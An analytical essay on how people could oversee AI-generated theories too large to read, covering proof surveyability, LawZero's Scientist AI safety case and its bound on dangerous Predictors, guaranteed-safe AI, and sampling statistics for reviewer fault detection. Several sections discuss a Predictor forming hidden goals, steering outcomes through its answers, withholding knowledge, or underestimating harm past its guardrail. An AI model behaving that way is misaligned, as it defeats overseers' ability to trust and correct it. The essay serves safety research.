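# Overseeing AI-generated theories that are too large to read in full

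## What makes a machine's theory too large to read?

A theory-outputting AI produces explicit theories and predictions based on them, instead of taking actions. A theory here is a set of statements about causes and mechanisms from which one can derive predictions. For example, "standing water increases the number of mosquitoes" and "mosquitoes carry malaria from person to person" together predict more malaria after a wet season. Some AI researchers hope that these systems will be safer than AIs that act, partly because people can read a theory before they rely on it. Two statements are easy to read, but a theory that covered all of medicine could contain far more than anyone can read.

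*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI. One part generates causal theories from observations, and another uses them to estimate the probability of any answer to any question. A more modest proposal, *Symbolic PFNs (SPFNs)*, is to train a language model to read data and write a statistical model of it in Stan, a programming language for such models. The user would get a program to read and run, whereas an ordinary predictor gives only the next data point.

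### Why the theories grow

Several theories usually fit the same observations. Scientist AI would therefore keep many of them and give each a probability. The posterior over theories is the set of probabilities that competing theories have once the system has taken the data into account. For a theory T and data D,

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × 2^(−L(T))

The first factor, the likelihood, is the probability of the data if the theory is true. The second, the prior, depends on L(T), the number of bits needed to express the theory in a chosen language. Bengio and colleagues make the prior fall exponentially with length. In the usual form, shown here, each extra bit halves the prior, so if two theories fit the data equally well and one is ten bits shorter, the shorter one is 1,024 times as probable.

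This penalizes long theories but does not rule them out. A longer theory still wins whenever its extra statements improve the fit by enough to outweigh the penalty for their length. Suppose one added statement raises the probability of each of 10,000 independent observations by one per cent. The likelihood then grows by a factor of about 2^143, which outweighs the penalty for any statement of up to 143 bits. A system that learns from a lot of data will find many statements that improve the fit enough to be included, and Bengio and colleagues set no upper limit on length.

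They also expect the prior to favour a world model made of "a large number" of simple, specialised mechanisms, each with as few variables as possible. Limits on computing power add more mechanisms. The equations of quantum physics are compact, but nobody can use them to work out how a large molecule behaves, so the system would also keep approximate theories from chemistry, and from biology for still larger systems. The theory would probably contain a great many statements, most of them short.

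Even so, there was good reason to expect such a theory to be easier to oversee than a neural network. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers with no explanation of what they represent. The theories in Scientist AI would instead describe causes and effects in mathematics or ordinary language, as human scientists do, and Bengio and colleagues call this "much more interpretable than a single, large and opaque neural network". They concede that the part that answers questions is itself a neural network, and that its quick answers would often be hard to interpret unless a user asked for more and more detailed explanations. They also concede that a theory could, as a last resort, include the parameters of a machine-learning predictor, though the prior would penalise the added length.

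This matters in practice for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence in a safety case for an AI that outputs theories would naturally include a statement that experts examined the theory and found no serious error. Since none of the experts read the whole theory, the strength of that evidence depends on what they did instead.

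### Surveyability

Mathematicians have argued about a similar case for half a century. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which holds that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. As Secco and Pereira (2017) describe it in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, the proof starts by assuming that some map needs five colours and takes the smallest such map. That map must contain at least one configuration from a certain list, but a map containing any configuration on the list can't be the smallest, which contradicts the assumption. Alfred Kempe, who attempted a proof in 1879, thought a list of four was enough. Appel and Haken needed 1,834, according to *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (2026), and a computer program checked each one.

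In a 1979 paper, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko wrote that traditional proofs are convincing, surveyable and formalizable (they can be recast as a derivation in a formal logical system). He accepted that the four-colour proof is convincing and formalizable. But it is not surveyable, because no one could verify the computer's calculations by hand in a lifetime. Trust in the result rests partly on trust in a machine, which is an empirical matter, and Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem has changed the meaning of "proof".

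Secco and Pereira point out that Tymoczko used "survey" loosely, sometimes to mean taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes to mean checking it step by step. Bassler (2006) made the missing distinction in *The surveyability of mathematical proof*. A proof is locally surveyable if a person can check each step, and globally surveyable if a person can grasp the whole and see why the steps together prove the theorem.

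A proof can be correct at every step and still not give a reader this kind of grasp. In 2005, Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, verified the proof of the four-colour theorem, and no serious doubt about the theorem remains. But *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* notes that there is still no proof a person could read to understand why four colours always suffice. Weatherall and Wolfson, in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, go further and argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value. There may also be a level between following single steps and grasping the whole proof. Lamberov (2024), in *Three Types of Surveyability of Mathematical Proof*, adds a "mesoscopic" kind of surveyability, in which a reader grasps elementary steps in groups. This is probably closest to how people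 read any long technical work.

Paul Teller objected in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the verification of a proof. A student's failure to follow a proof does not make it a proof in some new sense, and neither does a mathematician's failure to follow a computer's output. On this view, surveyability comes in degrees and depends on the reader. Appel's memory of an early talk on the four-color theorem supports this. Listeners over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty could not believe that 700 pages of hand calculation were. Teller's objection is a good one about the concept of proof, but it does not help an overseer, because a safety case needs verification.

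### From proofs to theories

The distinction between local and global applies to empirical theories with little change. A reviewer can check a fragment, a part small enough for one person to read, such as one mechanism and its stated causes, without understanding the whole theory. Readability still depends on the reader, since a fragment that is clear to a pharmacologist may be opaque to a physicist.

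If a proof's premises hold and every step is valid, the theorem is true, even if a thousand different people did the checking. The same is not true of a theory, whose predictions can be wrong even when every statement in it is true, because it has left out a cause. A theory of how the body clears a drug might describe twelve pathways correctly and omit a thirteenth that matters only in patients with kidney disease. A reviewer who checks the statements one at a time will not find the missing pathway.

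Checking a theory also differs from checking a proof. A reviewer can check whether a proof step follows from earlier ones by applying rules, but to check whether an enzyme slows down above a certain temperature, the reviewer has to know the answer, look it up or run an experiment. When the theory attaches a probability to a statement, such as 0.9, the reviewer must also judge whether it is too high.

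A single invalid step can ruin a proof, which is why Appel and Haken took pains to show that an error found by a student, Ulrich Schmidt, in the 1980s left their result intact. A theory can be useful even when it contains errors. Engineers use Newton's mechanics every day, although it is false in detail. So an overseer can accept a theory with some errors, but needs to know roughly how many there are and whether any of them affects a prediction that people will act on. Comparing predictions with outcomes helps and requires no reading of the theory, but it covers only situations that have already occurred, and a safety case often concerns situations that have not.

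### A million statements

Suppose a theory contains 1,000,000 statements and a reviewer checks 100 a day, or about one every five minutes. Reading the whole theory would take 10,000 working days, or 40 years at 250 working days a year. New data would have changed the posterior long before the reviewer finished. These numbers are illustrative, since no one has yet built such a theory.

The most obvious obstacle is the number of statements. Dividing them among more reviewers improves local surveyability but not global surveyability. A thousand reviewers could read a million statements in ten days, but each would read only a thousand of them. If two statements look fine separately but contradict each other, and statements are assigned at random, the chance that the same reviewer gets both is about one in a thousand. Nor can anyone check all the pairs, of which there are about 500 billion.

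Unfamiliar concepts are a separate obstacle that has little to do with size. A machine might find that the best predictor of some disease is a quantity that no human science has named. A theory about that quantity could have only fifty statements and still confuse every reader. Reading more of the theory, or choosing better which parts to read, may not help much. Someone would have to teach people the concept or translate it.

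A theory can also be too large to read because the meaning of one statement depends on many others. For example, "exposure above the threshold activates the secondary pathway" is short and uses ordinary words, but a reader cannot judge it without knowing which threshold and which pathway, and the theory may define those through further mechanisms. If each statement relies on three others, and each of those on three more, then following the references five levels down means reading 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 further statements, assuming no overlap. At 100 statements a day, checking that one sentence would take most of a working week. The preference for mechanisms with few variables limits how many statements each one relies on directly, but not how many levels of references a reader must follow.

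Partial inspection is mainly a response to two problems, the number of statements in a theory and their dependence on one another. Reading small fragments saves time but makes the second problem harder to handle, because it removes the context that gives a statement its meaning.

### Are explicit models more readable at all?

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, John Wentworth (2022) argues that explicit theories are no easier to interpret than deep learning systems. Wentworth's example is a textbook causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which makes the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. Wentworth argues that the diagram seems clear only because of its labels. The labels play no part in the mathematics, so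 replacing "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings gives the same results. Interpreting a model means connecting its internal parts to things in the world, and checking that a node labelled "tree" tracks trees is as hard as checking the same of a neuron. On this view, labels can do harm because readers see a familiar word and assume they know what the node represents.

Tan Zhi Xuan, then a doctoral student at MIT working on probabilistic programming, disagreed. *All of xuan's Comments + Replies* points to large symbolic models that are useful and far more interpretable than neural networks, "even if too complex for any single individual to understand". The examples are the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan, which models how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. xuan also distinguishes structural interpretability, which lets a reader follow how the parts fit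 together, from informative names. Some programs learn time-series models that are structurally interpretable, so a reader can tell from the model whether the series has a trend or repeats itself. Language models might help supply better names later.

Steve Byrnes, replying to xuan, doubts that this holds as models grow. A model of handwritten characters may be readable, but a model of the whole world, from the colour of tyres to the tricks mathematicians use, might be a billion times more complicated. Byrnes suspects that neither kind of model will be readable by the time AI reaches human-level generality. In a separate comment on Wentworth's post, Byrnes says that a symbolic model with 5 parameters is obviously easier to read than a network with 5,000. With a trillion parameters against a quadrillion, nobody can read either model, though the symbolic one may still be easier by comparison.

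*Research Agenda*, a later plan for building symbolic world-models, replies that readable models of the world already exist, because people can interpret their own. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because people use their beliefs a few at a time and never review them all at once, and using one's own model is different from auditing someone else's.

Wentworth is right that a familiar word guarantees nothing. His argument has less force against a theory in natural language, because the network that draws inferences takes the words as input, and different words would change its answers. Even so, the network may not use "threshold" as a pharmacologist would. Byrnes is right about scale. The lesson of xuan's examples still holds, with a caveat. No one understands all of a game engine, but people wrote it in modules, and for most modules somebody knows what the code is for. A machine's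 theory would also have modules, but no person would have written them. It would still consist of separate statements with stated causes, unlike a neural network's weights, so a reviewer could pick one out, read it and ask what follows from it.

Four kinds of partial inspection make use of this. In a spot-check, people review fragments of the theory, usually picked at random. In a query, they ask the system what its theory implies and get back a probability or a derivation. A local explanation describes why the system gave a particular answer. A layered summary condenses summaries of smaller parts, so a reader can start at the top and open it level by level.

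## What does the Scientist AI safety case ask people to inspect?

Scientist AI is the main project of LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montréal whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio. Three texts set out the design between February 2025 and July 2026, and they give human readers a smaller role over time. In the first text, people question the system's explanations until they are satisfied. By the third, the safety argument is mostly about how training works, and its central theorem would hold even if nobody read any of the theory.

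### From theories to fragments

The compact theories that Bengio and colleagues expected in 2025 would not answer most questions by themselves. People rarely state every cause of the thing they ask about, so a neural network has to average over the unstated causes and the competing theories. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but in daily life relies on fast intuition that may be hard to put into words. The network's quick answers would likewise be hard to interpret, although they would often be more precise.

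The Scientist AI safety case proposed that people inspect a theory too large to read in full by asking the system questions about it. The system would attach a summary explanation to an answer, and a user or another AI could "query deeper into any part" of it, as scientists do when they review each other's work. In 2025 this was still a goal. Researchers had tried the methods for sampling theories only in single domains, on theories short enough for a fairly small network to write out.

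Even in this version, nobody would receive the whole theory. A sample from the world model describes "a piece of a causal model", meaning some statements and the links that show which of them cause which. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) leaves the rest unwritten. Its design has an estimator, a neural network that gives probabilities, and a generator, which proposes hypotheses and causal claims for the estimator to assess. These claims make explicit parts of a causal model that were "previously only implicit within the estimator". Until the generator writes a part down, that part exists only in the network's weights.

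A few months later, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defined causal models over so many variables that no model can be an explicit list of equations. It suggests thinking of each model as a computer program that takes a variable as input and returns that variable's mechanism, with a finite set of direct causes. A person running the program would see only one mechanism at a time.

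Partial inspection is therefore the normal way to read a theory in Scientist AI, whatever its length. An overseer can't spot-check the theory by picking a page at random, as they could with an encyclopedia, because Scientist AI produces statements only when somebody asks a question, and the reply contains whatever statements the generator has learned to propose. The overseer would first have to draw up a list of questions and then sample from it.

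Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as a neutral estimator assesses them. The idea comes from the theory of proof systems, where a limited but trustworthy verifier can make good use of a powerful but possibly unreliable prover. The estimator therefore checks a fragment before people do. Fornasiere and colleagues also expect that any goals the estimator had picked up would be harder to hide, because predictions have to pass through explicit causal claims. How much this helps depends on how many predictions pass through such claims, and the July 2026 paper also allows answers that skip them.

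### How the system produces an answer

In the July paper, the estimator becomes the Predictor, which assigns probabilities to statements. The generator becomes the Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements that can support an answer. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predicted harm from releasing it is too high.

Before training, a program sorts the data. It records direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven results as facts. It records everything else as communication acts, which state only that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the Flat Earth Society has claimed that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards at 9.8 m/s². The dataset records as fact only that the society made this claim, and the system has to work out whether the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues specify what this sorting must achieve but do not give an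 algorithm for it.

The Predictor takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the posterior probability that y is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor gives a probability of 0.05 to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. The same text calls the Predictor a "queryable" network of theories, although the user in this example receives only a number.

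The Explainer offers a slower route. Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient's drug level will pass a safe limit. The Explainer might propose a statement that nobody has observed directly, such as "this patient's kidneys clear the drug slowly". The Predictor then supplies three numbers. It might give the statement a probability of 0.2, and put the chance of an unsafe level at 0.7 if the statement is true and 0.1 if it is false. The answer is

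0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22

In general, P(y) = Σ P(z) P(y | z), where the sum runs over the possible truth values z of the proposed statements. The Explainer proposes several small sets of statements, and the system averages the results. Training penalises the Predictor when its quick answer differs from the answer it reaches this way. Ordinary language models get no such training. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven and found that the answers of the two most consistent models already matched to within two percentage points on average, while three others had inconsistencies that rewording the question did not remove.

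On the slow route, a user can see the proposed statements as well as the number, but the quick route gives only the number unless somebody asks for more. LawZero's *Research* page calls the system's predictions "transparent, auditable and verifiable", which at best describes the slow route.

The guardrail then uses the Predictor again, this time on a harmful event H that the designers have described in words. It compares the probability of H if the system releases the answer with the probability if it does not. Writing logit(p) for ln(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds, the guardrail withholds the answer when

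logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold) ≥ α

where α is a threshold chosen in advance. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance of success at 55 per cent. It also puts the chance of harm from releasing that figure at 30 per cent, so the system returns no prediction. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1 per cent, the difference in log-odds would be about 3.75, a 42-fold rise in the odds.

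One network supplies both the answer and the estimate of harm. If it badly underestimates harm, the guardrail will pass answers it should stop, and the design has no separate model to check the estimate. The theorem is about how likely training is to produce such a network.

### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if running it behind its own guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. They calculate this increase using probabilities from the true posterior, because a dangerous Predictor's own estimates would be misleadingly low.

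Training starts from a random network and lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the Predictor's answers are from the posterior. The authors group Predictors with nearly the same loss into bands. Their Theorem 5.26 then holds at every step of training:

P(training has produced a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell describes the random starting point. In each band, some fraction of the possible starting networks is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions. C_bad describes training. It is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction in any band. If at most one starting network in a billion is dangerous in every band, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. (These numbers are invented.)

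The proof takes a few lines. After training, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most C_bad times its starting value, and so at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is a weighted average of these fractions, so it cannot exceed that limit either. The Scientist AI safety case describes the theorem as "algebraic" once the reader grants the premise about C_bad. That premise requires only that C_bad be finite. If C_bad × R_shell were more than 1, the theorem would still be true but would offer no protection, so the protection depends on the size of the two factors.

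The argument for R_shell is that serious harm requires coordination. The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where the harm occurs only if the guardrail misjudges 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The paper presents this figure as illustrative, and its theorem does not assume independence. Without independence, the fraction could be far larger. For example, perhaps one Predictor in a hundred would underestimate the harm of flattery in general, and that flaw alone might lead it to make all 10,000 errors.

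The safety case's reply is that errors spread over so many answers tend to raise the loss and so move the Predictor to a different band. This does not fix the simple bound, because R_shell is the worst case over all bands. It helps more with the refined bound in the appendix, which weights each band by the chance that training is in it. A caveat in the appendix is that dangerous Predictors may stop being rare if the errors that matter for harm barely affect the loss.

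For C_bad, the Scientist AI safety case argues that nothing in training points towards dangerous Predictors, because training rewards a match with the posterior and could favour dangerous Predictors only through an accidental correlation. This is plausible, but the safety case does not derive a number from it.

The Scientist AI safety case proves the step from the two factors to the bound. It also proves that if the Predictor converges to the posterior, it will rarely be confident where the posterior is not. It does not prove that the Predictor converges, that either factor is small, or that the system's statements mean what people take them to mean. It also assumes that the posterior itself would be safe behind the guardrail. This could fail if many answers each stay under the threshold α but together do more harm than A_safe allows, and the safety case states that this has to be checked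 or assumed away for each use.

They admit that neither factor is "directly computable in practice", and propose trying to refute the claim that R_shell is small. Researchers would train many Predictors and search narrow bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim, although finding none would not establish it. The low-loss bands matter most because the Predictor that people use will be in one of them, but they are also the hardest to sample because a random network almost never predicts well.

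The Scientist AI safety case suggests testing the assumptions about meaning by having people inspect samples of the Explainer's statements. People could also give the system pairs of queries that differ only in wording or language, or in whether they ask what is true or what someone claimed. A reviewer who reads fragments can therefore contribute to the safety case by checking, for example, that "the drug is toxic" is about the drug and not about what people tend to write about it.

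### Conditions on training

The argument for a small C_bad rests on consequence-invariance, which means that training never rewards a Predictor for what its answers bring about. The Predictor may still learn to forecast those effects. The formal definition is a symmetry condition. If future outcomes that were equally likely in advance are swapped, training must treat a Predictor and its swapped version alike.

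One of the paper's examples is a number that moves one step left or right at a time, in a direction that depends partly on the published prediction. Left and right are mirror images here, so an invariant Predictor that pulls the number towards +5 on one side must pull it equally towards −5 on the other. It therefore cannot steer the number to +5 from every starting point. The paper notes that the symmetry does not rule out steering towards 0, which is its own mirror image.

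Bengio and colleagues describe the requirement as "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior". Querying the finished system cannot show that its training was invariant, however many queries are made. They hope to write a training objective that is invariant by definition. An auditor could then read the objective and the code, which should be far shorter than the theory. The auditor would also have to find out what the developers did outside the code. If a team trained ten versions and kept the one whose published forecasts had turned out best, that choice would violate the requirement even if the code for each training run was faultless.

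Requirement 5.17 is that the training queries relevant to H carry at least a fixed share of the total weight. The loss is a weighted average over all training queries, so if those queries had little weight, a Predictor could score well while misjudging every question about harm. Suppose their share is one in a million and the loss on a single query lies between 0 and 1. A Predictor that is wrong about all of them then scores at most 0.000001 worse than one that is right, and the two may well fall into the same band. With a share of one in ten, the gap could be as large as 0.1.

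The Scientist AI safety case leaves the size of the share to the designers. It adds that uniform coverage of this kind would also make training consequence-invariant, so the list of training queries is worth auditing. But the list has to include every query whose answer, once released, could change the probability of H. Identifying those queries takes a good theory of the world, and the designers may have no better one than the system they are training.

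### What the argument leaves out

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee. The argument covers only the risk that the Predictor develops hidden goals. It does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on top of the Predictor.

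The theorem excludes honest mistakes, which are the errors a reader of fragments is most likely to catch. A pharmacologist, for example, may well notice that a mechanism has cause and effect reversed. The theorem concerns a Predictor that might give thousands of slightly low estimates of harm, each plausible by itself, so someone who read only one would have little reason to object. Expert review of fragments and the theorem therefore protect against largely different failures, and good results from one are weak evidence about the other.

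The argument also does not cover gaps in the data. It judges safety against the posterior, which reflects only what the data support. If no patient in the data had kidney disease, the posterior may assign a low probability of harm to a dose that would kill such a patient. The guardrail would then release the recommendation, and a Predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would count as safe. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems do not settle whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards.

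The argument also leaves out beliefs that the system cannot put into words. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report what it knows "eliciting latent knowledge", and Scientist AI's designers say that they have solved it only in part. As a fallback, they argue that a hidden goal in the network's weights would either show up in the Explainer's statements, where an auditor could find it, or produce coordinated errors, which the theorem makes unlikely. The first half of that argument works only if somebody reads the statements and recognises what they reveal. Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* accepts that the system may withhold knowledge, but argues that people can trust the answers it gives with high confidence.

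### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), an earlier proposal by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, gives people something different to inspect. It describes a system with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues cited the proposal as a precedent for using an explicit world model to obtain safety guarantees.

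The guarantee is a proof about the model, so it holds in the world only as far as the model is right. A dosing program can be correctly proven never to cause an overdose in the model and still cause one in a patient whose body clears the drug through a pathway that the model omits. Scientist AI offers no comparable proof, but it has some protection against this error because it averages over competing theories, and a theory that includes the pathway may keep enough probability to trigger the guardrail.

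Guaranteed-safe AI is most convincing where the world model is short. Bengio and colleagues point out that the whole model for the board game Go is about a page of code, so one person can read it and confirm that it states the rules. They also note that methods based on explicit models have done best in games and simulations, where the model is given, and have generally been less successful where a system has to learn it. A world model for medicine would have to be learned, at least in part, and would be about as hard to read as any other theory of medicine. The verifier would check what follows from the model, but people would still have to judge whether the model was true.

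Under the Scientist AI argument, people would have to inspect evidence for these claims:

- The sorting program treats claims as claims, and reserves factual wording for measurements, executed code and proven results. Reviewers can compare samples of its output with the original sources.
- The Explainer's statements mean what an ordinary reader takes them to mean, and they show no sign of a hidden goal. This takes reading fragments and comparing answers to paired queries.
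- Neither the training code nor the choice among trained versions rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers.
- Queries relevant to H carry enough weight in training, and the list of them leaves out nothing important.
- The data say enough about the relevant hazards for the posterior to recognise them.
- The description of H covers the harms that people care about, and the limits α and A_safe are strict enough, including for many answers taken together.
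- The code around the Predictor, which decides what to release, follows explicit criteria that an auditor has reviewed.

Guaranteed-safe AI needs inspection for fewer claims, but the first of them is very large:

- The world model includes every cause that could lead to a violation of the specification, and describes each one correctly or at least cautiously.
- The specification rules out the harms that people care about.
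- The program that checks the proof works, and the AI in use is the same one that the proof describes.

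## What does a random sample of a theory show?

An overseer can check several of these claims only by reading fragments of the theory, and the simplest way to choose them is at random. Random sampling lets the overseer calculate what the fragments imply about the statements nobody read, which is impossible if reviewers pick whatever looks interesting. For this calculation, the overseer must draw the fragments from a fixed list, normally the list of the theory's statements. If the overseer drew from Scientist AI's list of questions instead, the result would cover only the statements that those questions produce.

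### The chance of drawing a fault

Suppose that a share p of the statements in a theory is faulty and a reviewer draws n of them at random. Each draw has a chance of 1 − p of producing a sound statement. If the theory is much larger than the sample, earlier draws barely affect later ones, so the chance that all n are sound is (1 − p)^n. The chance of drawing at least one faulty statement is therefore

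1 − (1 − p)^n

A reviewer who reads 100 statements a day can check a random sample of 3,000 in 30 working days. If the theory has 1,000,000 statements and 1,000 of them are faulty, the chance that the sample includes at least one faulty statement is about 95 per cent. If only one statement is faulty, the chance is 0.3 per cent, and the reviewer would have to read 950,000 statements to raise it to 95 per cent. The reviewer would have to read so many because a fault in one statement of an ordinary theory does not show in the others. In certain specially encoded proofs, by contrast, a few random checks are enough to expose any error.

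The size of the theory has little effect on the sample needed. A theory of a billion statements with one fault in every thousand would also need a sample of only 3,000 statements, although it would contain a million faults.

A safety case would usually report a clean sample, in which the reviewer found nothing wrong. To see what that implies, we can look for the fault rate at which a clean sample would still turn up 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

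p ≈ 3/n

If a random sample of n statements contains no faults and is a small part of the theory, the fault rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean statements the bound is 0.1 per cent, so a theory of a million statements could still contain about 1,000 faults. Lowering the bound to ten faults would take a clean sample of about 260,000 statements, which would take one reviewer more than ten years to check.

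The 95 per cent figure means that a theory with more faults than the bound would produce a clean sample less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this theory has fewer than 1,000 faults, which also depends on what the overseer had reason to believe beforehand. If every fault rate seemed equally likely at the start, that probability is also about 95 per cent. An overseer who already had reason to expect many faults should find a clean sample less reassuring.

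### Faults that reviewers read and miss

The calculations so far assume that the reviewer notices every fault in the sample. If the reviewer notices only a fraction d of them, the detection rate, then each draw exposes a fault with probability p × d, which replaces p in the formulas. With d at 0.3, the chance of finding at least one fault when 1,000 statements are faulty falls from 95 per cent to about 59 per cent. If the reviewer finds no faults in the sample, the upper bound on the fault rate becomes 3/(n × d), which allows about 3,300 faulty statements. Reviewers would have to read 10,000 statements to bring the chance back to 95 per cent.

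| Faulty statements in 1,000,000 | Chance that a sample of 3,000 exposes at least one, d = 1 | The same, d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| 10 | 3% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 26% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 59% |
| 3,300 | over 99.9% | 95% |

Reviewers can still bound the number of faults in a theory when they find faults in the sample. If reviewers with a detection rate of 0.3 find exactly one fault in 3,000 statements, the 95 per cent upper limit is about 5,300 faults, compared with about 3,300 if they find none.

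Reading more statements once is a better use of time than having two people read each one, unless the two have different expertise. If one reader notices 30 per cent of faults, reading 6,000 statements once is equivalent to 1,800 perfect readings. With the same effort, two people could read the same 3,000 statements. If they miss faults independently, together they notice 51 per cent of them, which is equivalent to 1,530 perfect readings.

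In these formulas, d is an average over the faults the theory actually contains. Suppose reviewers notice 60 per cent of reversed causes and never notice a wrong threshold. If the two faults are equally common, d is 0.3 and the bound is right. If all the faults are wrong thresholds, d is zero, and a clean sample is compatible with any number of them.

### Planted errors

Researchers have measured detection rates by planting errors in scientific papers and counting how many the reviewers report. Godlee and colleagues (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers*, took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference to this number.

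A larger trial at the *BMJ* gave similar results. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. The reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the major errors in the three papers, or 29 to 33 per cent. The trial mainly tested training, and neither a face-to-face course nor a self-taught package helped much. Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and likewise concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

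Individual reviewers varied a lot around these averages. *Keep calm and carry on* reports a standard deviation of 1.9 errors on the first paper. Reviewers also noticed some errors far more often than others. Over 60 per cent of those who recommended rejection noticed that the allocation of patients to treatments was biased, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of those who did not. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes another experiment, in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68 per cent did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

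The example uses 0.3 because of these results, but they may not carry over to fragments of a theory. The reviewers had a whole paper to read and could choose what to mention, so some may have noticed errors and left them out. Someone checking a single mechanism has less to overlook. But the reviewers could also see the paper's methods and data, and many of the planted errors broke well-known rules of trial design. Someone checking a bare statement that an enzyme slows down above a certain temperature has no such clues.

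For statements like that, the detection rate probably depends on how much effort the reviewer puts into looking things up. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI reviewer that checked drafts of company figures against official filings. The reviewer caught none of the planted defects with no lookups, 32 per cent with one, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine. A human reviewer with five minutes per statement may not have time for many lookups. The AI reviewer also checked more when the experimenters told it that errors were more common. If people do the same, their detection rate will be lowest for theories with a good reputation, and a safety case is likely to be about such a theory.

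The overseer could estimate d directly, rather than borrow a figure from medical journals, by planting 100 errors among the 3,000 sampled fragments and counting how many the reviewers report. If they report 30, d probably lies between 0.21 and 0.40. A cautious calculation would use 0.21, in which case the theory could still contain about 4,800 faults even if the reviewers found no real ones in the sample. This method works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones, and they may easily be too obvious. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), AI models caught nearly all of the first set. Litvak needed several rounds, and had to delete information as well as alter it, to produce errors that were hard enough to be useful.

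### AI reviewers

AI reviewers can read every statement in a theory, so they do not need a sample, but they detect only some of the errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 83 published papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1 per cent of them, and only 6.1 per cent of the errors it reported matched a known one. *FLAWS* (2025) used 713 errors that language models had inserted into papers to invalidate their main claims. GPT-5 identified 39.1 per cent of these when it could name ten suspect passages per paper.

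*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 29 errors from SPOT, all in equations or proofs. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2 per cent of them, and Google's tool, which uses the same model, found 89.7 per cent. The tool divides a paper into segments, uses more computing power on the harder ones and gives each reviewing agent the full paper for context. Access to the full paper matters for theories, because an agent can concentrate on a fragment and still see the statements that give it meaning. Both figures are much higher than o3's but not comparable with them, because they cover only one kind of error and come from a grader that accepted any logically equivalent description.

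*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve systems on 357 errors inserted into 30 recent preprints in astrophysics and machine learning. The best found 71 per cent of the errors in astrophysics and 81 per cent in machine learning, and the strongest systems found more than half of the subtle errors. Results varied widely by model. With the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 found 60.5 per cent of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9 per cent. Misreported citations were the hardest errors to find. The system that had to fetch and read each cited paper caught 46.7 per cent of them in astrophysics, and no other caught more than 26.7 per cent. One of the others, Claude Code, could have fetched the papers but never did. An overseer may have to require reviewers to check claims, because giving them the means to do so is apparently not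 enough.

Litvak's own test used 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. These tests used models released by mid-2026, so newer ones may well do better.

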